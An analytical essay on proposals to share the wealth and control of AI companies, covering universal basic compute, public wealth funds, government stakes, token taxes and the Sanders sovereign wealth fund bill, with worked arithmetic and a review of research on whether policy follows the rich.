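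It also matters whether people get a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the total. A fixed share is worth that fraction of the world's total spending on tokens. If the price per token falls by 90% while use grows twentyfold, total spending doubles, and so does the value of everyone's share. Altman told Von that he wanted something that would "compound", which fits a fixed share much better than a fixed trillion tokens.

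A trillion tokens is also nearly as much as OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses in a year, which is about 1.2 trillion, or 100 billion a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). If Altman meant a trillion tokens a year, each person's allotment would be worth $3.6 million at the price in the example. Allotments for eight billion people would be worth about $29 quadrillion, or about 240 times the yearly output of the world economy, so he must have had far lower prices in mind.

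The price of tokens would have to fall about 24,000-fold for all the allotments together to be worth 1% of today's world output. If the price fell tenfold a year, that would take a little over four years. Each person's trillion tokens would then sell for $150. Everyone on Earth could use nearly as much AI as the heaviest user at OpenAI does now, but selling the tokens would not cover anyone's rent. Allotments worth $12,000 a year to each person would total about 80% of today's world output, so they could replace wages only in a much larger economy.

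### Whether recipients would own part of the productivity

The owner of a thing can normally decide how to use it, keep what it earns, sell it, and stop others from taking it. A person with tokens might be able to sell them and keep whatever the tokens produced, but the provider would still choose the model and set the usage rules, the price, and the grounds for closing an account.

OpenAI used two of these powers on the same day in November 2026. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. It also tightened the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which the company said might constrain some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). People reselling Astra tokens would have had to cut their prices, since nobody pays a reseller more than OpenAI charges. Some security researchers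 would no longer have been able to use their tokens for the work they wanted to do.

Altman's example of donating compute to cancer research has a similar limit. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, its specialized life sciences model, only through a program for approved users. A recipient could give tokens to a laboratory, but the laboratory might still need OpenAI's permission to spend them on the most suitable model. OpenAI has good reasons to restrict access, because a model that helps with medicine may also help someone make a biological weapon, but the restriction lets the company decide which laboratories can use the model.

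An allotment of tokens that only OpenAI would redeem would resemble company scrip, the private money that some American mining and lumber companies paid their workers. Scrip was usually good only at the company's own store, so the employer could cut real wages by raising prices there. Unlike those workers, people would not have to work for OpenAI to get the tokens. If the law made every large provider accept the tokens, they would be more like food vouchers. Those limit what people can buy, but many competing shops accept them, and the public agency that issues them does not sell the food.

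A plot of land gives its owner much more independence. The owner chooses what to grow, and whoever sold the land cannot change the soil. The nearest equivalent in computing would be a legal right to time on the chips themselves, which people could use to run any open model they chose. That model would probably be some months behind the best ones, but no company could change its rules. The owner of the datacenter could still cut the connection, so the right would depend on courts to enforce it. Chips also become obsolete within several years, so even people who owned them outright would have to keep paying for new ones.

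### The case for compute and the replies

The best argument for universal basic compute is that it gives people something they can produce with and protects them if computing power becomes scarce. Altman expects companies to sell AI by the meter, and warns that a shortage would push access toward the wealthy or force governments to ration it, according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water*. An equal allotment is a simple way to ration it. In the example above, after a tenfold price rise, a person given cash can buy only 50 tasks, while a person given tokens can still do 500.

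Compute could also limit company power more directly than cash does. If the law set aside 40% of all AI capacity for the public, companies could not use that 40% for their own projects without buying it back. People could pool their portions. A million people with 1 billion tokens each would together have as many tokens as 800 of OpenAI's heaviest users, enough for a union or a group of universities to run its own large research program.

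People given a share of computing power could easily sell it back. Those who most need money would sell to the highest bidder, which might be an AI company or one of its biggest customers. Russia had this problem in the early 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. A ban on resale would keep the computing power spread out, but then a share wouldn't help someone who needs to buy food.

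Some critics think the supplier would benefit most. One reader comment on Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* compares Altman's interest in the idea to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programs that get money spent on its products. Another objects that taxpayers would be subsidizing OpenAI and helping it lock out competitors. These are anonymous comments about a passing remark, but the objection is fair if the government buys the tokens. At list price, 1 billion tokens a year for each of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $970 billion, and the money would go to AI companies. If the law instead made the companies provide the capacity for free, as a kind of tax, their owners would bear the cost. Altman has not said which he has in mind.

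Economists have paid more attention to a related idea, universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that the economists Korinek and Lockwood favor spreading shares in AI companies widely, partly as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop.

The paper's model treats AI software and capital separately. If people must still do some essential tasks, the software's share of output shrinks toward zero in the long run, while capital keeps a stable share. If AI can do every essential task, capital's share approaches 100%, and who holds the software no longer affects inequality. This counts against tokens as a source of income, because software that can do almost anything may still earn very little once it is abundant. Stockholders would share in a company's profits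 whether those profits came from software, chips or something else, but people reselling a fixed number of tokens would do well only if tokens stayed expensive.

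## Public funds and taxes that give citizens a share

In March 2021, three years before he suggested giving people tokens, Altman published "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay with a detailed plan for giving them company stock. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Altman expected AI to lower the price of almost everything in a similar way, because labor makes up much of what goods cost. He thought that as machines did more of the work, wages would matter less and most wealth would come from companies and land. He wanted the government to tax companies and land instead of labor.

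### The American Equity Fund

Altman called his public wealth fund the American Equity Fund. Every company above a certain value would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of the company's value each year, most easily by issuing new ones. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value each year in cash. The fund would divide what it received among all citizens over 18, partly in shares and partly in dollars.

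He estimated what this would pay after ten years. He assumed that American companies and private land would both double in value, and that the new taxes would then reduce each value by 15%.

| | Companies | Private land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Value ten years later, before the effect of the tax | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Value after a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
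| Yearly levy at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 |

The two payments add up to $13,600 a year, though Altman put the total at about $13,500. Companies and landowners would together pay $3.4 trillion a year, compared with the about $4 trillion the federal government collected in 2021.

The 15% fall looks too small. Suppose a share costs $100 and pays its owner $3 this year, with the payment growing over time. The levy shrinks the owner's part of the company by about 2.5% a year, so a buyer who wants the same return as before needs a first-year payment of 5.5% of the price rather than 3%. The share would then be worth about $55. If company values fell by 45% instead of 15%, the part of each adult's payment that comes from companies would drop from $8,500 to $5,500. The fall would be smaller if investors had few better alternatives,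 which might happen if AI made American companies far more profitable than anything else.

Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can hide profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also liked that citizens would want share prices to rise, as other stockholders do. Critics of public ownership now object mainly to this shared interest. To keep voters from awarding themselves ever larger payments, he suggested a constitutional amendment limiting the tax rates. Under his plan, people could sell the shares they had received but could not sell or borrow against future payments, so nobody could lose a lifetime of payments because of one bad year.

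If citizens kept every share they received under the plan, they would own about 22% of each large company after ten years and half after 28. But Altman did not explain how 250 million people, each with a few shares in hundreds of companies, would use their votes.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea in its April 2026 policy paper, with much less detail. In a paragraph that Gardels reproduces, OpenAI describes a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a stake, including those who own no investments. The fund could buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and other firms that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens.

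OpenAI did not specify the fund's size, the source of its assets, the yearly payment, or who would run it and vote its shares. The company wants policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to finance the fund. The proposal is less precise than Altman's 2021 essay, which included a tax rate, a tax base and a dollar figure, though OpenAI presented the proposal as a starting point for discussion. By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the paper and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

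The source of the assets matters more than the other gaps because it determines who gives anything up. The government could seed a public wealth fund by borrowing $40 billion to buy OpenAI stock from existing investors. Those investors would get $40 billion in cash, and the public would get an asset and a debt of equal size. OpenAI could also seed the fund by giving it new shares for free, in which case existing owners would bear the cost.

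Nobody knows whether AI developers, chipmakers, or the businesses that use AI will keep most of the profits, so spreading the money across many firms avoids betting on one group. A diversified fund would hold only a small part of any one AI company, so it would have little influence over it.

The paper discusses taxes separately. OpenAI expects AI to move income from wages to profits and capital gains, which would weaken the payroll taxes that fund programs such as Social Security. The paper lists possible replacements without giving rates, including higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income, "sustained AI-driven returns" and automated labor.

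### The talks about 5% of OpenAI

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modeled on Alaska's. He had raised this plan with President Donald Trump and two members of the cabinet, Howard Lutnick (commerce) and Scott Bessent (treasury). He had also spoken recently to Senator Bernie Sanders, who was seeking a far larger stake. Altman had first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025.

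Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5% was worth $42.6 billion. That comes to about $125 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would pay each person about $5 a year.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to larger funds. The middle row applies Altman's 5% to the largest AI companies, and the last row uses the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects from taking half of the same companies.

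| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

Defenders of a small stake can answer that it would grow with the company, but OpenAI would need to be worth $171 trillion for a 5% stake to pay everyone $1,000 a year at the same rate. That is more than the world economy now produces in a year.

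Altman's offer also looks small compared with his own earlier plan. Under the 2021 levy, OpenAI would have owed 2.5% of its value every year, so a single gift of 5% equals about two years of the tax. Part of the gift would come from a charity. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion at the March valuation. That money would go to Americans, although the Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity.

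According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were at a very early stage and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. One possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the federal savings accounts for children. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favor with the administration. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, co-host Sebastian Mallaby also raised the possibility that Altman was trying to make friends in Washington.

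The timing supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Six days before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and US export controls had kept two of Anthropic's models switched off for most of June. AI companies had good reason that summer to want friendlier treatment. But Altman had been proposing public stakes in companies since 2021, long before the government asked OpenAI to delay that release.

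Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. If OpenAI gives up 5% alone, its investors bear a cost that its competitors' investors avoid.

### Trump's interest and the Intel terms

Trump had been talking about public ownership since at least June. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* quotes him saying the public could "essentially become a partner". Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred equity to cash payments. No legal mechanism for such an equity transfer existed when *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) covered Trump's plan to meet the AI companies.

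Trump was a little less enthusiastic by October, or at least vaguer. He told TIME that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, adding "Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal by early December. The nearest thing to a result was a planned private gift. On November 20 Bessent said that one of Anthropic's co-founders planned a large donation to Trump accounts, but he did not name the donor or give the amount (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*).

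The administration has a model for owning part of a technology company. In August 2025 it bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, mostly with grants that Congress had already approved under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, though chip stocks in general had also risen sharply. The deal gives citizens no right to a payment from the gains.

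Forkast describes the government's stake in Intel as "passive, non-voting" and expects OpenAI to want something similar. The stake is passive, since the terms Intel announced in 2025 give the government no board seat and no special access to information. But the shares do have votes, which the government agreed to cast with Intel's board on matters that need stockholders' approval, with limited exceptions.

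The government's 9.9% of Intel's votes automatically goes to the board's side, which makes the board stronger than it would be if those shares had no votes. If all stockholders vote, opponents of a board proposal need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to reach half of the total. A public stake in an AI company on these terms would give the executives a large, reliable ally among the stockholders.

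Ordinary shares in OpenAI would not give the US government a say in choosing the board, because that right belongs to the Foundation's Class N shares. Whether it owned 5% or 40% of the company, the government would still have to rely on its powers as a regulator.

### Amodei's taxes

Amodei has mostly proposed taxing AI companies rather than giving the public shares in them. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he suggested a "token tax." The government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earned each time someone used its model, and would redistribute the money. He acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest.

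If the AI industry took in $3 trillion a year, as in Amodei's scenario from January 2026, the tax would raise $90 billion, or about $260 for each American. That assumes the US government could tax all of the industry's revenue, including sales abroad. Unlike the schemes that depend on profit, a revenue tax starts paying at once, even while a company is losing money, and executives cannot avoid it by spending more on datacenters.

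A 3% tax on revenue also takes a much larger share of some companies' profits than others'. A company with $100 of revenue and $50 of costs pays $3 of its $50 profit, or 6%. A company that pays $95 for access to someone else's model and resells it for $100 pays $3 of its $5 profit, or 60%. Customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices. People who download an open model and run it on their own machines generate no taxable revenue, so a high rate would push users toward those models.

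Later, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas from outside experts. Some were narrow, such as removing the $5,250 limit on tax-free educational assistance from employers, to make retraining workers cheaper relative to dismissing them. The tax scholar David Gamage wanted to close what he calls the "partnership gap", which lets some large businesses avoid company-level tax. Reforms like these would matter even if AI changed the economy slowly.

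In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called for more progressive taxes, either general ones or ones aimed at AI companies. His practical argument to other rich people was that if they refused to help design these taxes, they would get a worse one from an angry public. By June he had an economic argument as well. Governments usually hesitate to tax heavily because they fear slowing growth. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI makes growth very fast and hard to stop, the danger is an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and the main task becomes sharing the gains.

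A tax on part of an AI company's extraordinary profits may do little harm if the company would have built its models anyway, but it could slow growth if investors paid for the datacenters only because they expected those profits. Amodei would accept some inefficiency, and thinks AI's productivity gains would probably make up for it.

His order of measures is also cautious. He puts better statistics on job losses first, then incentives to keep people employed, including tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs and insurance that covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Long-term income support comes last, and he gives no rate for the company or capital gains taxes that would pay for it. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reported that Anthropic also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

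Amodei comes closest to Altman when he names universal capital accounts as another option. Each person would have an investment account that grew over time. Axios quotes Anthropic's policy paper as favoring "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people in jobs exposed to AI. "Pre-distributive" means that people own assets before the profits arrive, so they do not depend on the government to tax and redistribute the money later.

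Amodei wants to control companies through regulation. Qualified outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. None of this requires the government to own a share of the companies. Amodei worries that AI may become too capable to entrust fully to "either governments or companies", and he wants each to limit the other, which would be difficult if the government owned half of each company.

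### The Sanders bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the only plan here that openly aims for control as well as money. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock.

The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue (Aruba Today, *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*), including those that reached that level later (Quartz, 2026). Companies with other operations would have to separate them from their AI business so that the public received half of the AI part.

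Much of the fund's money depends on that separation. A $7 trillion fund holding half of each AI business implies that those businesses are worth $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI would contribute $426 billion, or about 6% of the fund, and most of the rest would have to come from much larger companies. Yet the market sets no separate price for, say, the AI inside a search engine. Lawyers and accountants would have to decide where the AI business ended, and companies would want as little as possible counted as AI.

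A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harmed Americans and support ones that helped them. In a newspaper essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sen. Bernie Sanders also promised the government "equal representation on each company's board".

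If the commission held half of the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, such as a merger or the election of a director, but it would need at least one other vote to pass a safety rule of its own. The same applies on a board divided equally between the public's directors and everyone else's, where a tie usually leaves things as they are. Executives would still make day-to-day decisions, including when to release a model, unless the board had agreed in advance to vote on them.

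The special classes of stock also complicate the transfer. Taking half of Anthropic's ordinary stock would leave the co-founders with their majority in the general vote and the trust with its power to elect most of the board. To provide the power Sanders describes, the law would have to override the companies' charters as well as transfer their shares. Congress could do this, since it can set conditions on companies, but the government would face a long court fight over whether it had taken property without paying for it.

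Sanders justifies the transfer by arguing that AI companies built their models from "the collective knowledge of humanity", including what tens of millions of people had written or made. On this view, the public is collecting a return on something it supplied. The argument supports some public claim more clearly than a claim to exactly half. It also supports a claim limited to Americans less clearly, since people all over the world wrote the training material.

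The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. That is about $1,020 per person, compared with $820 at 4%. Sanders would eventually use the fund's growth for health care, education and housing too. His office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. This is partly right, because the government would not have paid for the stock and so could not lose its own money, but the fund would lose as much on its half as private investors did on theirs. A 50% fall in AI stocks would also cut the dividend by 50%.

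Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted that the general idea had supporters in the industry and in both parties. Sanders, Trump and Altman all favored some public ownership of AI companies in the summer of 2026, though they wanted very different things from it.

### What Alaska and Norway do

Both Altman and Sanders refer to existing public funds, especially Alaska's. Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of its revenue from oil and mineral leases and royalties into a permanent fund. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Adults and children can generally apply if they have lived in the state for a full calendar year and intend to stay.

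Each year since 2018, the state has withdrawn a percentage, now 5%, of the fund's average value over five years. The averaging keeps one bad year in the markets from severely disrupting the budget. The legislature decides how to split the money between dividends and public services. The fund holds more than $80 billion, around $110,000 per resident, so the 5% comes to about $5,400 each. Residents receive far less than that in cash because lawmakers have cut the dividend to pay for other things.

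Norway uses its fund to support the national budget instead of paying citizens directly. The fund, the largest in the world at roughly $2 trillion, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad. The government is guided by a rule that withdrawals should average about 3% a year, the expected return after inflation. That is worth about $10,700 a year for each Norwegian, in the form of schools, hospitals, pensions and lower taxes. Citizens influence how the money is spent only through elections.

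The managers of both funds also vote their shares as investors. Alaskans own their fund collectively, but the state corporation that runs it and the managers it hires vote its shares, aiming to earn a good return. In Norway, the investment arm of the central bank votes at thousands of company meetings a year and announces most of its votes five days ahead. It does not seek to run the companies, and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them.

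The Norwegian fund's small stakes give it little influence over companies. In November 2025 the fund, which owned a little over 1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than three quarters of the votes supported it. A fund on this model could give Americans a fair income from AI companies and a public record of how it voted, but it would rarely change the result of a vote.

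The comparison with oil fails in two ways. Alaska and Norway had legal rights over the oil before companies extracted it, so they could demand payment in exchange for access. AI companies are already private, and the government has to persuade them to give up shares or pass a law taking them. Alaska and Norway also turned money from one risky industry into thousands of investments, so a collapse in oil prices would not destroy the savings. A fund full of AI stock would concentrate the savings in one risky industry, and its dividends would be lowest just when an AI crash was putting people out of work.

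A fund could make the public's income less dependent on the AI industry by gradually selling its AI shares and buying other assets, but it would lose the votes attached to those shares. Sanders's commission cannot do this and keep half of the votes in the industry unless it separates the votes from the stock.

### A government that profits from AI

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims of giving the public influence over AI and a share of the money, but object to pursuing them through stock. A government that owned half of an AI company would gain when the company's value rose, so it would have a reason to weaken regulation, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and users, hold back competitors, and push AI into places where it does not belong. They think some AI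 billionaires are open to the idea because they expect the resulting favorable policy to be worth more than the stock they give up.

The conflict could arise at OpenAI, which was discussing a government stake while the government was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, officials who delayed a release would also reduce the value of a public asset. A Tom's Hardware reader said that a government with shares would have more reason to rescue the company if it failed.

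This incentive depends heavily on the size of the stake. The federal government already takes up to 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it gains as much as $21 when a company earns another $100. A 5% stake would raise that gain to about $25, and a 50% stake would raise it to about $60. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, the public would lose about $12 per person on a 5% stake in OpenAI and about $2,050 per person on a $7 trillion fund. Politicians could ignore a loss of $12 per person, but a loss of $2,050 would become an election issue.

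Schneier and his co-author use Norway as a warning. They argue that the fund's oil company shares do not seem to have made those companies greener, while the government's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. The example is weaker than they suggest, because Norway depends on oil mainly through heavy taxes on production and direct ownership of its own fields, rather than through the fund's small holdings in foreign companies. The fund's technology shares are a better example. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government revised the rules, partly out of concern that the old ones might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies, on which it had come to rely heavily.

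Their alternative is to seek money and influence by separate means. For money, they favor taxes, such as a tax on tokens or Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on datacenters' energy use. For influence, they propose an AI Public Option, meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. Companies would have to match or beat the public model to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss language model that public researchers trained on a public supercomputer with appropriately licensed data.

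Taxes do not remove the conflict, though. A government that pays for hospitals with a token tax will want people to use more tokens, and Norway's experience suggests that tax revenue can be as hard to give up as dividends. Still, the conflict is easier to limit with taxes than with stock ownership. A tax on energy use gives the government no direct interest in any one company's profits, and Congress can change a tax rate without first selling trillions of dollars in stock.

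Supporters of public stakes can reasonably reply that Norway's managers and American pension funds behave like investors because they have a duty to earn good returns. Sanders's office says his commission's job would be to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones, and it could vote for a slower or safer release even if the shares fell. The senator also argues that the alternative is to leave decisions to a handful of billionaires, who have a much stronger financial interest in AI than any member of the public would. A tax would collect money from those billionaires but would not give anyone else a vote on what the companies do.

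This answer works best if the commission can resist pressure from the people who receive the dividend. The bill makes that harder by promising them 5% of the fund each year. If AI stocks fell by a fifth, everyone's payment would drop from about $1,020 to about $820, and a commissioner who had voted to slow a release would be easy to blame. The president would nominate that commissioner's successor. A president who wanted to use the companies for political ends would have a further reason to care about the nomination, because the commission would hold half the votes in each company.

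The government can also intervene without owning stock in a company, as it did in June 2026 when it delayed one company's model and took two of another's off the market. Those cases involved public law, whose limits courts and Congress can debate openly. Board votes at a private company are harder for outsiders to see, but they could settle questions that regulators seldom touch, such as what a model is for, whom it serves first and how much the company spends on safety.

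Public AI would also affect some of those decisions, because a public institution would make them for its own model. Apertus shows that this can be done openly, though Schneier and Nathan Sanders concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. A public model that far behind puts little pressure on a company whose customers need the best available. It could still handle routine work, so a school or city office that disliked a company's terms could use it instead.

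## Does sharing wealth also share control?

A government that built its own model would decide how that model behaved, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still decide about theirs. Control of advanced AI consists mainly of five kinds of decision:

- what to train and when to release it, including how long to test a model first
- what rules the model follows, such as which requests it refuses and whose instructions win when they conflict
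- who gets access, at what price and on what terms
- who directs the company, meaning who chooses the board and the chief executive
- what the law requires of AI companies

Legislators, regulators and courts decide what the law requires, and the companies decide whatever the law leaves open. The companies also try to influence the law by spending money on politics and offering their expertise. Digital Watch warns that when leading AI firms help design AI rules, the rules may protect those firms, for example through compliance costs that smaller competitors cannot afford.

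The table shows which decisions each scheme would take away from companies. Companies do not formally make the law, so the last column shows whether each scheme would reduce their influence over it.

| Scheme | Training and release | Model's rules | Access | Who directs the company | Less company influence over law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped return | No | No | No | No | A little |
| Windfall commitment | No | No | No | No | A little |
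| Pledged shares | No | No | No | Only if recipients get enough votes | A little |
| Cash payments | No | No | No | No | Perhaps, if recipients organize |
| Compute | No | Only for open models | Partly | No | No |
| Non-voting public stake | No | No | No | No | No, and perhaps more |
| Voting public stake | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, with enough votes or seats | No, and perhaps more |

The table leaves out any control rights that a company adds separately. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but that power did not come from the profit cap. At Anthropic, no gift of ordinary stock could outweigh the founders' fixed 50.1% of the general vote. The compute entries assume that people have a legal right to computing capacity they can use to run open models.

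A public stake with half of the votes would shift the most control, but that control would be limited because a board normally chooses the chief executive and approves major plans, while staff decide what a chatbot refuses to do. A stake of either kind might also increase the companies' influence over the law, because a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to be lenient with them.

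### How shared money could still limit companies

Defenders of wealth-sharing can accept almost every "No" in the table. They only need to show that shared wealth would change the law, since the law can limit everything else a company does. They argue that money buys political influence, which lets a few very rich people block rules they dislike. Spreading the money would leave those people with less to spend and everyone else with more. People with a secure income could also afford to strike, or to join or fund a campaign, to press the government to act.

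If this argument is right, sharing wealth could give the public more control over AI companies without the companies giving up any votes. A government that depended less on rich donors and more on an organized public could require outside testing or equal access even if the founders objected. The argument fails if money matters little in politics, if donors keep their influence after sharing their wealth, or if people with secure incomes do not organize.

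### Whether policy follows the rich

The best-known evidence that money brings political influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It covers 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the middle of the income scale and at the 90th percentile, noted which interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether it happened within four years.

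Considered alone, support from middle earners predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. (A higher coefficient means the chance of a change rises more steeply with support.) When Gilens and Page put middle earners, the affluent and interest groups into the same model, the coefficient for middle earners fell to 0.03, while that for the affluent was 0.76. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get the policies they want mainly when richer people want them too.

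Omar Bashir (2015) showed in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that this method can easily miss real influence. Middle earners and the affluent mostly want the same things. The correlation between their views was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors, and a statistical model has trouble separating the influence of two groups that agree so often. Bashir created artificial data in which middle earners had about half as much influence as the affluent, then ran the same kind of analysis. In more than a fifth of his trials, the analysis estimated the influence of middle earners at almost zero. In the real cases where the two groups disagreed, he found that each got its way about equally often.

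Gilens had tried to avoid this problem in earlier work by studying only policies on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in each of two sets of data disappears or reverses when someone combines them. Four invented bills show how this can happen:

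| Bill | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 50% |

In this example, Congress gives the poor and the rich equal weight, so a bill's chance of passing starts as the average of the two groups' support. Bills A and B then get 20 more points because business groups happen to like them. Between A and B, and between C and D, the bill with more support has the better chance of passing. But across all four bills, support among the rich seems to decide everything and support among the poor seems to make no difference, because the average chance is 50% whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the poor are in favor. A researcher who pooled the bills would wrongly conclude that Congress ignored the poor.

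The views of the affluent and the poor are too similar for these data to show whom politicians listen to, so Enns does not conclude that everyone has equal influence. When he simulated a country whose politicians responded only to the affluent, even his corrected method wrongly attributed some influence to the poor. He could compare the public as a whole with business groups, and found that policy responded to both, with no statistically significant difference between them. Enns also cites a study that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the richest and poorest neighborhoods had voted on the same proposals. It did not find that poorer people were less well represented.

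The two sides had argued about this before. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns had found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. In a reply that Enns quotes in *Reconsidering the Middle*, Gilens wrote that policy does not match middle-class wishes often enough to satisfy middle-income Americans. Both could be right, since a government can respond to ordinary people and still disappoint them.

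None of this research measures the influence of billionaires. The 90th percentile in 2022 was a family income of about $155,000, which Enns illustrates with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*, told Enns it was hard to imagine that influence did not rise a lot between the 90th and 100th percentiles, and Enns agreed. The polls also covered only proposals that were already public issues, so they would miss any influence that rich people used to keep a proposal from coming up. Overall, the evidence that ordinary voters are powerless is weak, but this research gives little reason to think that an AI billionaire is powerless.

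### AI money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 US midterms were a more direct test. AI companies and their backers funded super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Its main rival is Public First, a network linked to the safeguards group that Anthropic funds. Anthropic told the group not to spend Anthropic's money on elections, but Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

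AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, with poor results. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's side put $4.8 million into South Carolina's Senate race and lost to a Democrat who had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI datacenters in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

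The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections, though the industry advocate Adam Kovacevich told the magazine it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

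Election results may understate the influence that the industry's money buys. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had wanted to make an example of him, and if other legislators now avoid writing AI laws, election results won't show that. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributes part of the industry's "outsized influence" over federal AI regulation to its donations. Money also seems to work better on issues that voters aren't following. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance observers told him that the industry had noticed its own unpopularity.

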